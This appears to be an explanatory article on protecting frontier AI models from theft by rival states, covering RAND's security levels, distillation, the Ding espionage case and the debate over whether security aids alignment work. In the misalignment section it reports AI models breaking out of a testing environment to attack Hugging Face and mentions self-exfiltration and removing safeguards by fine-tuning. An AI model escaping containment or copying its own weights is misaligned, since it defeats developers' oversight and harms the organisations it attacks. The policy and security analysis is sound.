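# Weight theft, espionage and misalignment: how protecting AI models from rival states affects work on keeping them under control

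## What are weight theft, algorithmic secrets and misalignment?

Weight theft is the unauthorised copying of a trained AI model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. A model is misaligned when it pursues goals or behaves in ways that its developers did not intend. Both problems can put a powerful system beyond its developers' control, and discussions of "AI security" often treat them as one, though they have different causes and require different work. Many proposals for securing advanced AI aim to stop rival states, above all China, from stealing models and the research behind them. People who worry about misalignment disagree about whether such proposals help or hinder their work.

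### What a thief gets with the weights

A modern AI model is a neural network, a web of simple calculating units in which every connection has a numerical strength, called a weight. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes training as a process of correction in which an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes a mistake, so that it does better. Nobody sets the weights by hand. Together they hold whatever the model has learned, such as French grammar or how to find a flaw in a bank's software.

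In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, the policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) put the size of a leading model's file at several terabytes. That would fit on one large hard drive, although getting so much data out of a company unnoticed (exfiltration) is hard. A copy works as well as the original because both files contain the same numbers, which carry out the same calculations on suitable chips. After a theft, the owner still has the model, may not know that a copy exists, and has no way to recall it.

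A thief who steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training, which is far higher than the cost of running the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research organisation RAND (2024), compares reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra with a running cost of less than half a cent per 750 words or so. Training takes data, expertise and an enormous amount of computing, and the weights are the result. Someone who steals them needs only enough chips to run the model and knowledge of its architecture (the layout of the network), which the structure of the weights may reveal.

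The thief can also get rid of the safeguards. Some are software that runs on the developer's servers, such as filters that block dangerous requests and monitoring that picks out suspicious accounts, so they are absent when someone runs the weights elsewhere. Others are in the weights themselves, because the developer has trained the model to refuse certain requests. The thief can undo that training by fine-tuning the model, which means continuing its training on a smaller set of new examples, in this case ones where it complies with harmful requests. Research reviewed by Bengio and colleagues shows that this works. Developers can make it harder by keeping dangerous material out of the original training data. According to one result in the same review, such filtering can be ten times as effective against hostile fine-tuning as defences added later, though it may reduce some useful abilities.

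Most of this evidence comes from open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights. Thefts may still have happened, since a competent spy service would not announce them. Leaks have happened. In 2024, RAND counted at least one model, and arguably two, that had leaked irreversibly while among the most capable of its time.

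### Taking the recipe, or the answers

A rival can benefit from a model without obtaining its weights. Algorithmic secrets are the unpublished methods and know-how that make AI training or use more effective. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), calls them algorithmic insights. They include network designs, ways of cleaning data and tricks for running a finished model with fewer resources. Some take tens of thousands of lines of code to express, while others fit into a single sentence, as Toner told the senators, and often leave a company when a researcher who knows them changes jobs. In 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal communication channels and stole information of this kind.

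Stolen weights are useful the same day, whereas a stolen method is of little use without the chips, data and engineers to apply it. But a well-equipped rival can use the method in every model it trains from then on. Between 2012 and 2023, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of language-model performance roughly every eight months. On that trend, a rival whose methods are a year behind needs about three times the computing to get the same result.

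Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that rewards a model for answers people prefer. An adversary who learned of it before publication would not have gained a model to run, but could have made any language model it trained more usable and better aligned. The example also shows that the know-how a company might keep from rivals can include methods for aligning models.

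Distillation is the training of one model on the outputs of another. The copier sends many questions to a stronger model (the "teacher") and trains a weaker one (the "student") on the answers. The technique is ordinary, and Google uses it to make its cheaper Gemini Flash models from its own larger ones. The dispute is over companies that distil a competitor's model against its terms of service. They don't need to break in, because they send their questions through the same paid interface as any other customer, often from accounts that hide who is asking. Toner cites a report by Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, that three Chinese firms had used over 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million such exchanges.

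How much distillation has helped Chinese developers is disputed. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a September advisory from the three US security agencies, names six firms and states that distillation is at the core of their development strategy, likely with the Chinese government's awareness. Toner, testifying in April from public information, thought distillation was unlikely to be even the main reason that Chinese firms keep up, and warned against policy that assumes they do not innovate. The advisory is later, and the agencies can draw on intelligence that she could not. Still, the billions of tokens (fragments of words) it describes show the scale of the firms' efforts, and it is much harder to tell how good their models would have been without distillation.

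Toner describes distillation as letting a developer speed up or skip parts of its own training, but it does not copy a whole model. Bengio and colleagues point out that it also cannot directly produce a model better than the best existing ones, because it needs an existing model to learn from. It resembles weight theft in that foreign laboratories can use it to acquire a model's abilities without its protections, a risk that Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* warns about. This can happen because a firm that wants coding skill, for example, collects answers about code and has no need to collect refusals.

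### Misalignment needs no adversary

*Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes an experiment in which researchers trained a simple AI agent to run through the levels of a video game and reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to reach it every time. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and still ran to the right-hand edge, because it had learned to go right rather than to seek the coin.

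Nobody had tampered with anything, and the reward was correct. But "get the coin" and "go right" earn identical scores as long as the coin stays on the right, so the training favoured neither, and no test on similar levels could have revealed which goal the agent had learned. A more capable agent would only have reached the wrong place faster. This separates misalignment from incompetence, and it is why CNAS expects some forms of misalignment to get worse as models improve.

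A more serious case than the game agent's missed coin occurred in July 2026. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) recounts that on 16 July Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, announced that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack on its systems. Days later OpenAI disclosed that its own models were responsible. *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that the models had broken out of a testing environment and that OpenAI was still investigating. The episode counts as misalignment on the broad definition, any behaviour the developers did not intend. It does not by itself establish that the models had a lasting aim of their own, comparable to the game agent's settled habit of going right.

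To Hugging Face it was an intrusion like any other, except in its source. Theft involves an adversary who wants something, and a defender can make the theft harder, deter it, or catch the person responsible. The model is only the thing being stolen. Misalignment arises when training produces a model that differs from what its designers intended, and the problem would be just as large if every hostile intelligence service closed. The remedies therefore differ too. Guards, encryption and background checks don't change a model's goals, and making a model well-behaved doesn't make it harder to copy.

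The two problems overlap in some ways. An adversary might tamper with a model so that it behaves like a misaligned one, and CNAS notes that many of the same tools help to detect both tampering and misalignment. A capable model might copy its own weights to outside machines, which is known as self-exfiltration. A thief who copies a misaligned model gets its faults along with its abilities, but probably not the records and staff that might have helped to find those faults.

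### Complementarity and displacement

Theft by a foreign state fits an old political pattern that scholars of international relations call securitization, in which people come to treat an issue as a security threat that justifies exceptional measures. Drawing on earlier theorists, *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) describes how a political actor starts this process by presenting something as a danger to the survival of what an audience values, and succeeds if the audience is persuaded, regardless of how great the danger really is.

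People disagree about how protecting models from theft affects work on misalignment. The hopeful view, complementarity, is that measures against theft also help to keep models under control. One way is containment. A developer that finds a serious fault in its model can withdraw or restrict it, but can't do the same to a copy in someone else's data centre. Some of the barriers against spies may also stop a misaligned model from escaping. Security also protects a lead, meaning the time by which one developer or country is ahead of the next in AI capability. A company whose nearest rival is a year behind can spend three months finding out why its model deceives its testers and still be ahead, but it will feel unable to take that time if the rival copied the weights last week.

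If security and alignment are complementary, alignment researchers should be able to point to particular controls, adopted to guard against spies, that they now use to monitor or confine models. Spending on security should increase funding for alignment, or at least not reduce it. Above all, there should be cases of developers using a lead to hold back a model while they fix it, because a lead used only to build the next model sooner does not improve safety.

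The more pessimistic answer is displacement, in which the focus on theft reduces the attention, money, legal duties or caution devoted to misalignment. Officials have limited time, so if attention were displaced, one would expect to see more hearings, advisories and specialist staff devoted to espionage while misalignment drops off the agenda. Displacement of money would show up in budgets and hiring. Toner describes a small version of this within security, where the effort to detect distillation could use up resources that would otherwise go to detecting Chinese use of AI for cyberattacks. Alignment could lose resources in the same way.

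Legislators may require developers to guard their weights but not to test for unintended behaviour, or companies may cite the risk of theft to escape duties that already exist. Toner told the senators that companies must not use worries about intellectual property as an excuse for withholding information about risks. She argued that the results of safety tests, the goals a company is training its models to pursue and its reasons for thinking its precautions sufficient overlap very little with the secrets a competitor would want. A developer's refusal to give a regulator this information on grounds of espionage would therefore be good evidence for displacement, unless the developer could show how a thief might use it.

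Racing is the loss of caution that occurs when a government or company comes to see a rival's progress as the main danger and accepts a less trustworthy model to move faster. The US Department of Defense's AI strategy of January 2026, which CNAS quotes, is an example because it rates the risks of moving too slowly above those of imperfect alignment. It is not yet an example of displacement, which involves fear of a rival's spies rather than its speed, and the department might have written the same sentence if nobody had ever tried to steal a model.

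All the evidence is hard to interpret because a third factor could explain it. If a government stops mentioning misalignment in its plans in the year it starts mentioning espionage, a change of president or a lobbying campaign might explain both. If a company's security and alignment teams grow together, the company may just be getting richer. Better evidence would be a fixed budget in which one team grew at the other's expense, a bill whose sponsors removed a testing requirement and cited China as the reason, or a developer that cited its lead when it postponed a release. Both hypotheses could also be true. Strong security at a laboratory could contain a dangerous model, while the argument used to get funding for that security persuaded legislators to stop asking what the model does.

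## What would it take to stop a state from stealing a frontier model?

Precautions that defeat a lone amateur do little against an intelligence agency, so whether a company's security is good enough depends on who is trying to get in. By early 2024 several AI developers had promised to protect their models in proportion to the dangers, but they had not specified which precautions would stop which attackers. RAND tried to do this in *Securing AI Model Weights*. Its researchers interviewed 32 people, including national security officials, insider-threat specialists and senior staff at leading AI companies. They asked how someone might steal the weights of a frontier model (one that at least matches the most capable models of its time) and what it would take to prevent it.

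### From attacks to security levels

The researchers listed 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting closer to the weights, in nine categories. Four cover familiar kinds of hacking: running unauthorised code, misusing someone's login, breaking the access control system, and bypassing it. The other five are attacks specific to AI (such as distillation), eavesdropping and access to closed networks, physical intrusion, tampering with suppliers, and gaining inside help through bribery, blackmail or a planted job candidate. Attackers have already used the vast majority of the 38. With so many routes, one strong defence can't make up for a weak one. Secure software won't protect the weights if an engineer takes a bribe or somebody has left a spare copy on a poorly protected machine.

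RAND then sorted attackers into five classes by the people, time and money behind a single operation. Experts rated from 1 to 5 how likely each class was to succeed with each attack in one such operation against an average technology company. RAND assigned each countermeasure to the lowest security level whose matching attacker class scored above 1 on the attack it counters, and adjusted the results in further rounds with the experts. Each of the five levels includes everything in the levels below it.

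| Level | Attacker | Resources for one operation (up to) | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Multifactor login; limits on who can open sensitive files; basic security training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers after easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; guarded data centres; outside security reviews |
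| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million; or an employee's own access | Interfaces that make the weights hard to copy; approval by several people for sensitive actions; an insider-threat programme |
| SL4 | Leading state services on standard operations | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million, plus state powers such as intercepting communications | Isolated storage for the weights; chips that shield data while processing it; occasional integrity tests of employees |
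| SL5 | The most capable states on their top priorities | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion, plus access developed over decades | A completely separate network; supervision of everyone who enters; hardware and software only from in-house or extremely reliable sources |

Eight of the 38 attacks scored 1 for the three weaker classes of attacker and higher for states, so a company can meet SL3 in full and still lack the defences those eight require. The work also changes in kind at SL4. At SL2 a company mostly applies well-known measures thoroughly, and at SL3 it reduces the number of people and programs that can touch the weights. From SL4 upwards, RAND no longer trusts software or general-purpose hardware at the critical points. A state may hold a stock of flaws unknown to manufacturers, and any single barrier may already be useless, so RAND calls for two independent layers of security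 at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

### Can anything stop a determined state?

RAND defines SL5, its highest security level, more cautiously than SL4. An SL4 system "can likely thwart" most standard state operations, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority ones. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 not yet possible, because no products on the market could protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state, and engineers still had to develop several of the measures on the SL5 list.

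The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and differed only on the details of SL3, but they disagreed fundamentally about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could ever be a significant hurdle to a leading state's highest-priority operation. The first view implies that the levels above SL3 are an unnecessary expense, and the second that SL5 can't provide the protection it is meant to.

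Public evidence can't settle how hard it would be to stop a state. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Experts who have seen classified cases therefore have different evidence from those who haven't, and anyone who counts only the known attacks will underestimate what states can do. Even if the pessimists are right, there is still a good reason to aim for SL4. RAND estimates that the top states can each run more than 100 standard operations a year but give top priority to only a handful. To steal a model from a company at SL4, a state would have to use one of those top-priority operations, though it might well decide that a frontier model is worth one.

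Experts also had narrower disagreements, including over hardware limits on how fast data can leave the system. Some insisted that a company can't secure its weights without cutting the number of people with authorised access to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. Almost all the experts favoured confidential computing, in which the chip keeps data sealed off from the rest of the machine even while processing it, though the technology was not ready for everyday use in mid-2024.

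A company that sells access to a model can't fully isolate it, because customers have to reach it over the internet. RAND's SL5 design therefore isolates the weights completely except where the model is serving users. For those cases, RAND recommended developing a sealed hardware module that would hold the weights and expose only a narrow interface for using them.

### Guarding what people know

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, 20 July 2026) applies the same method to know-how, with the help of 20 experts. It keeps the nine categories and five classes of attacker and identifies 44 attack vectors, six of them specific to know-how. One of the six is tampering with training data so that a model gives secrets away. The others depend on what people say or what an outsider can see or hear: former employees, secrets coaxed out in conversation, surveillance from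 inside or outside the building, and a glance at someone's screen.

Know-how is harder to guard than terabytes of weights, partly because a thief can memorize it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend. Their example is the attention mechanism of the transformer, the network design behind most current language models, which is compact enough that someone could have given it away in an overheard phone call.

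A training method is also in many places at once. It may exist as code, in an internal document, in slides for management and in the memory of everyone who worked on it, and each form is open to different attacks. A company can keep its weights on a few servers and let staff use them through an interface that doesn't expose the file, but it can't do that with a training method, because the people who apply the method have to understand it.

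The experts judged several attacks feasible even for amateurs, because these attacks rely on the defender's mistakes, such as exposed passwords, badly configured systems and careless former staff. The workshop participants worried most about human intelligence, which means recruiting and manipulating people.

The 2026 report therefore adds five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, to the levels for weights. A company can choose, for example, SL4 for its weights and ISL2 for its methods. ISL1 adds little beyond software that monitors key machines for intrusions. At ISL2 teams share sensitive research only with colleagues who need it, and departing employees go through a formal exit procedure. At ISL3 the company divides this research into compartments, each with its own list of authorised people, bans personal devices, and uses automated monitoring to detect unusual behaviour by staff. At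 ISL4 encryption separates the compartments, shielding keeps radio signals inside the building, and the company restricts international travel. At ISL5 the most sensitive work happens only in isolated, approved sites, possibly with living quarters, and nobody belongs to more than one of the top compartments.

The last two levels would drastically change daily life at a laboratory. Experts from the intelligence world mostly thought measures such as shielded rooms were essential against states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that they were worth the money. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that both sides accepted that strong security was necessary and costly, but disagreed about whether a particular company's secrets justified the disruption.

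A state with its own chips and engineers might be satisfied with stealing only the methods. If a company reached SL5 for its weights but stayed at ISL2 for everything else, any serious spy service could still steal its methods.

### A draft standard for SL5

RAND described what SL5 should achieve but not how to build it. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, took on that question with security engineers from AI companies, government specialists and data-centre operators. The first draft of its standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), dates from March 2026 and builds on a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

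The design places weight enclaves inside a network with no connection to the internet (an "air gap"). The network may link several sites by encrypted lines, but each enclave sits within a single facility, and only machines in an enclave have direct access to the weights. Programs must be tested and cryptographically signed before they can run in an enclave, and nobody may write and run code there interactively. A physical limit on outgoing data is meant to keep the weights in even if every other defence fails. Larger transfers have to travel on encrypted storage media. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this could make it impractical to train one model across several data centres.

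The buildings resemble the facilities where governments handle their most sensitive secrets. Shielding stops electronic emissions from leaking out, the entrances have interlocking doors, and at least two authorised people must be present at all times. Any operation on the weights also requires more than one person. The company sorts employees into five tiers by what they can access. Everyone fills in a background questionnaire modelled on the one for US government clearances, and for the higher tiers the company also interviews the candidate and referees.

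Getting suitable chips will take longer. SL5 calls for processors that protect the weights even when an attacker controls the computer around them or has physical access to the hardware. According to Thiergart and colleagues, current commercial chips don't meet this standard. Nvidia's Blackwell processors, for instance, still rely partly on the host computer's main processor for protection, and commercial security designs don't protect against physical attacks. Manufacturers need years to build in such features, so an AI company has to request them long before it needs them.

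For this reason the first draft covers only measures with long lead times. The task force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. It calls this "optionality", meaning that a company does the slow work now and decides later whether to accept the restrictions. The main intended user is a company close to automating AI research. Such a company would get more value from using a model internally than from selling access to it, which would ease the conflict between isolation and serving customers.

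Thiergart and colleagues' design for SL5 relies on a private company vetting its staff well enough, on someone reliably detecting malicious material in training data, and on encrypted long-distance lines holding out against a state. They leave open whether each of these is possible, so the draft does not prove that SL5 is attainable.

### Why the plans call for government help

In 2025 Sella Nevo, the first author of RAND's 2024 report, proposed a national programme to close such gaps. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, published by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, calls for two to three years of work across US government agencies under the White House's National Security Council and science office. The plan covers hardware, software, staff, buildings and shared services such as counterintelligence. Agencies would audit the software that AI companies depend on,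 map the chip supply chain, and send teams from the National Security Agency, Cyber Command and the CIA to attack important AI systems every quarter and report what they found.

The largest item is a secure data centre. Nevo wrote that no existing facility could both make full use of a frontier model and defend it against a top state. The government would begin with a feasibility study and then build small prototypes that run finished models but don't train new ones. Full-scale sites would follow at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own the sites and run them with private partners, as the Department of Energy does with its national laboratories. Nevo, like the task force, wanted the tools ready in advance without requiring anyone to use them at once.

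One economic argument for public money is that a company bears only some of the harm from theft or sabotage. If a foreign intelligence service hides a backdoor in a model for use in wartime, the developer's peacetime profits don't suffer. A developer also falls behind its competitors if it spends heavily on security and they don't. Market incentives therefore lead to some protection, but less than the country as a whole would want.

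States also have resources and legal powers that companies lack. Government agencies hold classified intelligence about who is attacking and how, and have hardware protections that they have been reluctant to share. They can also investigate people in ways that a private employer legally can't. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society what mattered most. The leaders' top answer was a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI, which no company could carry out alone.

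Copying government methods wholesale would not work either. Thiergart (2025), in the talk *Security*, pointed out that US security clearances take too long for the industry and that many of its technical staff are not US citizens. Moving researchers next to data centres in the desert would also be very hard. The Task Force's private vetting scheme partly responds to these problems, though its designers concede it may not be enough.

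These sources agree that government involvement is needed, but they are not independent of each other. Nevo helped write both RAND reports, *AI Security Priorities* and the sprint proposal, and the task force took its target from RAND. Three contributors to Gekker and colleagues' paper work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers and could gain from the recommendations, as the paper discloses. The arguments about clearances and intelligence hold regardless of who makes them, because companies lack those powers. The claim that only a government could build the data centre rests more on judgement about cost and incentives, and the richest AI companies have far more money to spend than they did in 2025.

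### Where the companies stand

In May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. A few of the most advanced might have had some SL4 measures, and some laboratories were much further behind. The estimate was Thiergart's own, based on contact with the companies, which did not publish such ratings.

That same month, Anthropic introduced stronger protections with Claude Opus 4. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes security measures aimed at non-state attackers. Anthropic's scale is separate from RAND's, but neither Level 3 covers a targeted operation by a major state.

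In the spring of 2026, *Closing the AI Security Gap* put the leading companies at roughly SL3. It credited Anthropic with one SL4 measure, allowing only approved programs to run, and with coming close to another by limiting outgoing data. It also lists several lapses at the company. In March a configuration error revealed information about its unreleased model Mythos Preview, and the company accidentally exposed the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code. In April an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos Preview through access that Anthropic had given to a contractor. Gaining access to a model is far short of copying its weights, but SL3 is supposed to deal with threats from insiders and suppliers, so the incidents suggest that "roughly SL3" is too high a rating.

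The fullest recent account from a company is Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, revised on 19 October 2026. Anthropic (2026) says it aims for its current models to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", but that it can't guarantee how well its defences will work against future attackers. It plans to complete a strong majority of a long list of improvements by 1 July 2027. The public version leaves out some details to avoid helping thieves, so outsiders can't check the work against RAND's levels.

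Anthropic has begun to explore something closer to SL5. Its *Previous goals* (2026) describes a project to simulate, on a very small scale, how the company's research would run under extreme security. In May the company postponed the first phase from mid-May to the end of September so that staff could concentrate on the general improvements, and said it was sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments to measure how much they would reduce productivity, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It had not concentrated on the matching physical security. It had also built a way to check that a model's answers come from a particular set of weights, which would help reveal whether a model had been secretly altered or replaced.

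There is less public evidence about the other developers, and it consists mostly of what they have promised. *AI companies aren't planning to secure* examined a version of Google DeepMind's framework that recommended SL2 to SL4 protection, depending on a model's abilities. OpenAI's commitments were vaguer and seemed to amount to SL2 or slightly better. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* estimates that frontier companies are at least several years from even a reduced form of SL5.

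A company that stays at the same security level may also become less safe, because RAND's scores describe what attackers could do in 2024. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that the time between the discovery of a software flaw and a confirmed way to exploit it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours in 2026. If AI lets ten criminals do what once took a hundred state specialists, SL3 measures will no longer stop the attackers RAND designed them for. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), models' ability to carry out cyberattacks was already the largest single cause of changes to Anthropic's latest risk assessment, including changes to the appendix on protecting weights.

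Anthropic thinks it plausible that, as soon as early 2027, its systems could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large teams of top researchers in fields including weapons and AI. Its general security improvements are due in July 2027, and the task force hopes to make SL5 available in 2028 or 2029. If those dates hold, a model valuable enough to justify a state's top-priority operation could exist for a year or more before its developer could protect it at SL5.

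## How did theft by rival states become a leading AI security concern?

Much of the early work on protecting AI models came from people who worried first about global catastrophe, not about China. In June 2019 Claire Zabel and Luke Muehlhauser, of the American foundation Open Philanthropy, published *Information security careers for GCR reduction* (GCR is short for global catastrophic risk). They suggested that people who wanted to prevent such catastrophes consider careers in computer security, because those skills might be crucial for handling the dangers of AI and biotechnology. Open Philanthropy later gave RAND millions of dollars for work on emerging technologies, including AI.

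This argument for security applies regardless of the thief's nationality, because a developer can't enforce its safeguards on a stolen copy. A terrorist group with the weights would be at least as alarming as a foreign ministry.

RAND's May 2024 report was influential mainly because its scale of security levels gave people a common way to describe how poor a laboratory's security was, and against which attackers. Google DeepMind linked its own safety framework to the scale, and campaigners for a national effort could now name SL5 as their target. Only states could threaten security at the top of the scale, so discussions of how far companies still had to go soon turned to foreign intelligence services.

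### The breach at OpenAI

Early in 2023 a hacker got into the internal messaging systems of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The hacker copied details about the design of the company's technology from an online forum where employees discussed their latest work, according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times report. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told the staff that April but made no public announcement. They did not think the hacker worked for a foreign government, according to Fortune (2024), and did not inform the FBI.

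Leopold Aschenbrenner, an OpenAI employee, drew a different lesson from the breach. He wrote a memo to the board arguing that the company was doing too little to stop foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI fired him in the spring of 2024, reportedly over a leak of sensitive information. The breach helped to start the best-known argument about theft by states, even though OpenAI did not attribute it to any state. If an unknown hacker could read the researchers' discussions, a competent spy service presumably could as well.

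### The case against Linwei Ding

The other early case was clearly linked to China, but the nature of the link took two and a half years to establish. In March 2024 US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer and Chinese national, with stealing trade secrets about the company's AI infrastructure. The material described the chips and software in the data centres where Google trains large models, but did not include any model's weights.

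Ding pasted the contents of confidential files into the Notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. Prosecutors said he began while an early-stage Chinese technology company was trying to recruit him. By the trial, they counted thousands of pages. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* reported that the defence argued the documents were not trade secrets.

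On 29 January 2026 a San Francisco jury took three hours to convict Ding on all 14 counts, seven of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* described the theft as carried out for the benefit of the People's Republic of China.

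On 20 August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the seven espionage counts, half of the verdict, because the evidence did not show that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). He left the theft counts in place, each of which carried up to ten years in prison. The ruling described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one year minus a day (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026).

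The US government continued to treat the matter as a foreign threat. In October it sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to Ding, according to *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026). MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* notes that Ding is appealing the conviction.

For more than two years, people who warned of Chinese espionage cited this case as their best public example. It is good evidence that an insider could carry secrets out of a company with some of the best security in the industry, using software that comes with every Mac, but poor evidence of a Chinese state operation. Beijing may still have gained something, even though a court did not find proof of intent. But the insider was a disorganised engineer with a start-up in mind, and had far fewer resources than RAND's top class of attacker, which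 has a thousand specialists.

### "Lock Down the Labs"

In June 2024 Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays on where AI was heading. The chapter on security, "Lock Down the Labs", expanded the complaint in his memo into an argument about national strategy. The argument rests on his forecast that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people, could arrive around 2027, and that the far more capable systems to follow would decide military competition between states. If so, he argued, every intelligence agency in the world would make AI its first priority, and companies that protected themselves like ordinary start-ups would have no chance of keeping them out.

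Aschenbrenner wanted to protect two assets on different timetables. He conceded that the weights of 2024 models hardly mattered, since a stolen GPT-4 would do little for China. But he argued that the weights of an AGI would matter enormously, and that work on protecting them had to begin at once because the new hardware and redesigned data centres it required would take years.

He thought algorithmic secrets already needed protection, because researchers were then inventing the methods that AGI would use. He estimated that better methods cut the computing needed for a given result about threefold each year, which is close to the trend RAND later reported. Keeping several years of such methods secret could be worth as much as having a computing cluster 10 to 100 times larger. American export controls on AI chips, he thought, might raise the cost of computing for Chinese laboratories by a factor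 of three. On those figures, leaking a single year's progress would cancel the effect of the controls.

He worried most about the theft of a model that could do AI research by itself. He expected such a model to set off an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster. A rival that stole the model just before the explosion could start its own, even if it had been far behind.

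Aschenbrenner argued that the theft would also hurt alignment work, because it would wipe out the American lead. He reasoned that China might then skip every precaution to win, and that the United States would feel forced to do the same. He thought a lead of one or two years would leave a reasonable margin for making the systems safe, but one or two months would leave none. He suggested, for example, that a developer might use the margin for six extra months of alignment research during the intelligence explosion.

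He also wrote that security is "the first line of defense against uncontrolled or misaligned AI systems, too". His example was a developer that fails to contain a rogue superintelligence because it did not build and test the system on a cluster cut off from the internet. He gave this point only one sentence and did not explain which defences against people breaking in would also work against a model trying to get out. Still, the essay, which is the most influential statement of the espionage threat, included both halves of the hopeful view, containment and time.

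Aschenbrenner's remedies come largely from the upper end of the scale in RAND's report, which he called the best public resource on the subject. They include isolated data centres, constant monitoring of staff and regular test attacks by the National Security Agency. He insisted that clusters serving finished models needed the same protection as those used for training, because companies would run their automated researchers there. He doubted that the companies could do this alone. An unnamed security expert had told him that even after an all-out private effort, China could probably still steal the weights if it made them its first priority, and that only something close to a government project could bring the odds of theft below 10 per cent.

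Aschenbrenner argued that heavy security was worth having even if it slowed research. He said a company that accepted a 10 per cent slowdown might lose ground to its American competitors, but the country would do better to keep 90 per cent of its speed as an advantage over China than to have every advance stolen. He called this conflict a tragedy of the commons. He also considered it reckless to believe, as some critics did, that America would stay ahead even if its secrets leaked, partly because China might build power stations and data centres faster and could then win with equally good models.

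Aschenbrenner cited a precedent from 1940, when the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish measurements showing that graphite could serve in a nuclear reactor. German physicists had measured graphite wrongly and, with no published figure to correct them, turned to heavy water, which Aschenbrenner says doomed their bomb project. The story supports keeping a particular result secret at a particular moment, but it is less useful as a guide to protecting a method that thousands of employees across several competing firms already know, which is how he described the situation at the AI laboratories.

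Aschenbrenner had stronger evidence of what state spies can do in general than of theft from AI laboratories. Extraordinary feats of state espionage are well documented, and his examples include the infiltration of an isolated atomic weapons programme and the theft of 22 million US security-clearance files. For theft from AI laboratories, he had the Ding indictment, gossip at San Francisco parties, and a remark by the investor Marc Andreessen, who called it his "own assumption" that China was downloading American AI research every night. Aschenbrenner predicted that laboratories would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in June 2026, and nobody outside the intelligence services can say whether he was right, because a successful theft of know-how may leave no trace.

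The argument that security leads to safety is also incomplete. A lead gives a developer the chance to slow down, but the essay doesn't identify anything that would make a company or a president take that chance. Aschenbrenner seems to have trusted that a responsible American project would slow down.

### Gladstone AI's superintelligence project

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) tied the argument more closely to national security. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, of the firm Gladstone AI, spent a year studying how the US government might build a superintelligence under its own protection. They interviewed more than 100 people, including former special forces operators, intelligence professionals and laboratory staff. A commission that advises Congress on China had already recommended a "Manhattan Project" for AGI in late 2024.

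Their central claim is that every leading American laboratory is "almost certainly CCP-penetrated" (CCP stands for the Chinese Communist Party). They also repeat an allegation that insiders made during their earlier investigation, from 2022 to early 2024, that foreign states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. One researcher told them of a running joke that his employer was the leading Chinese AI laboratory, because China was probably spying on everything it did.

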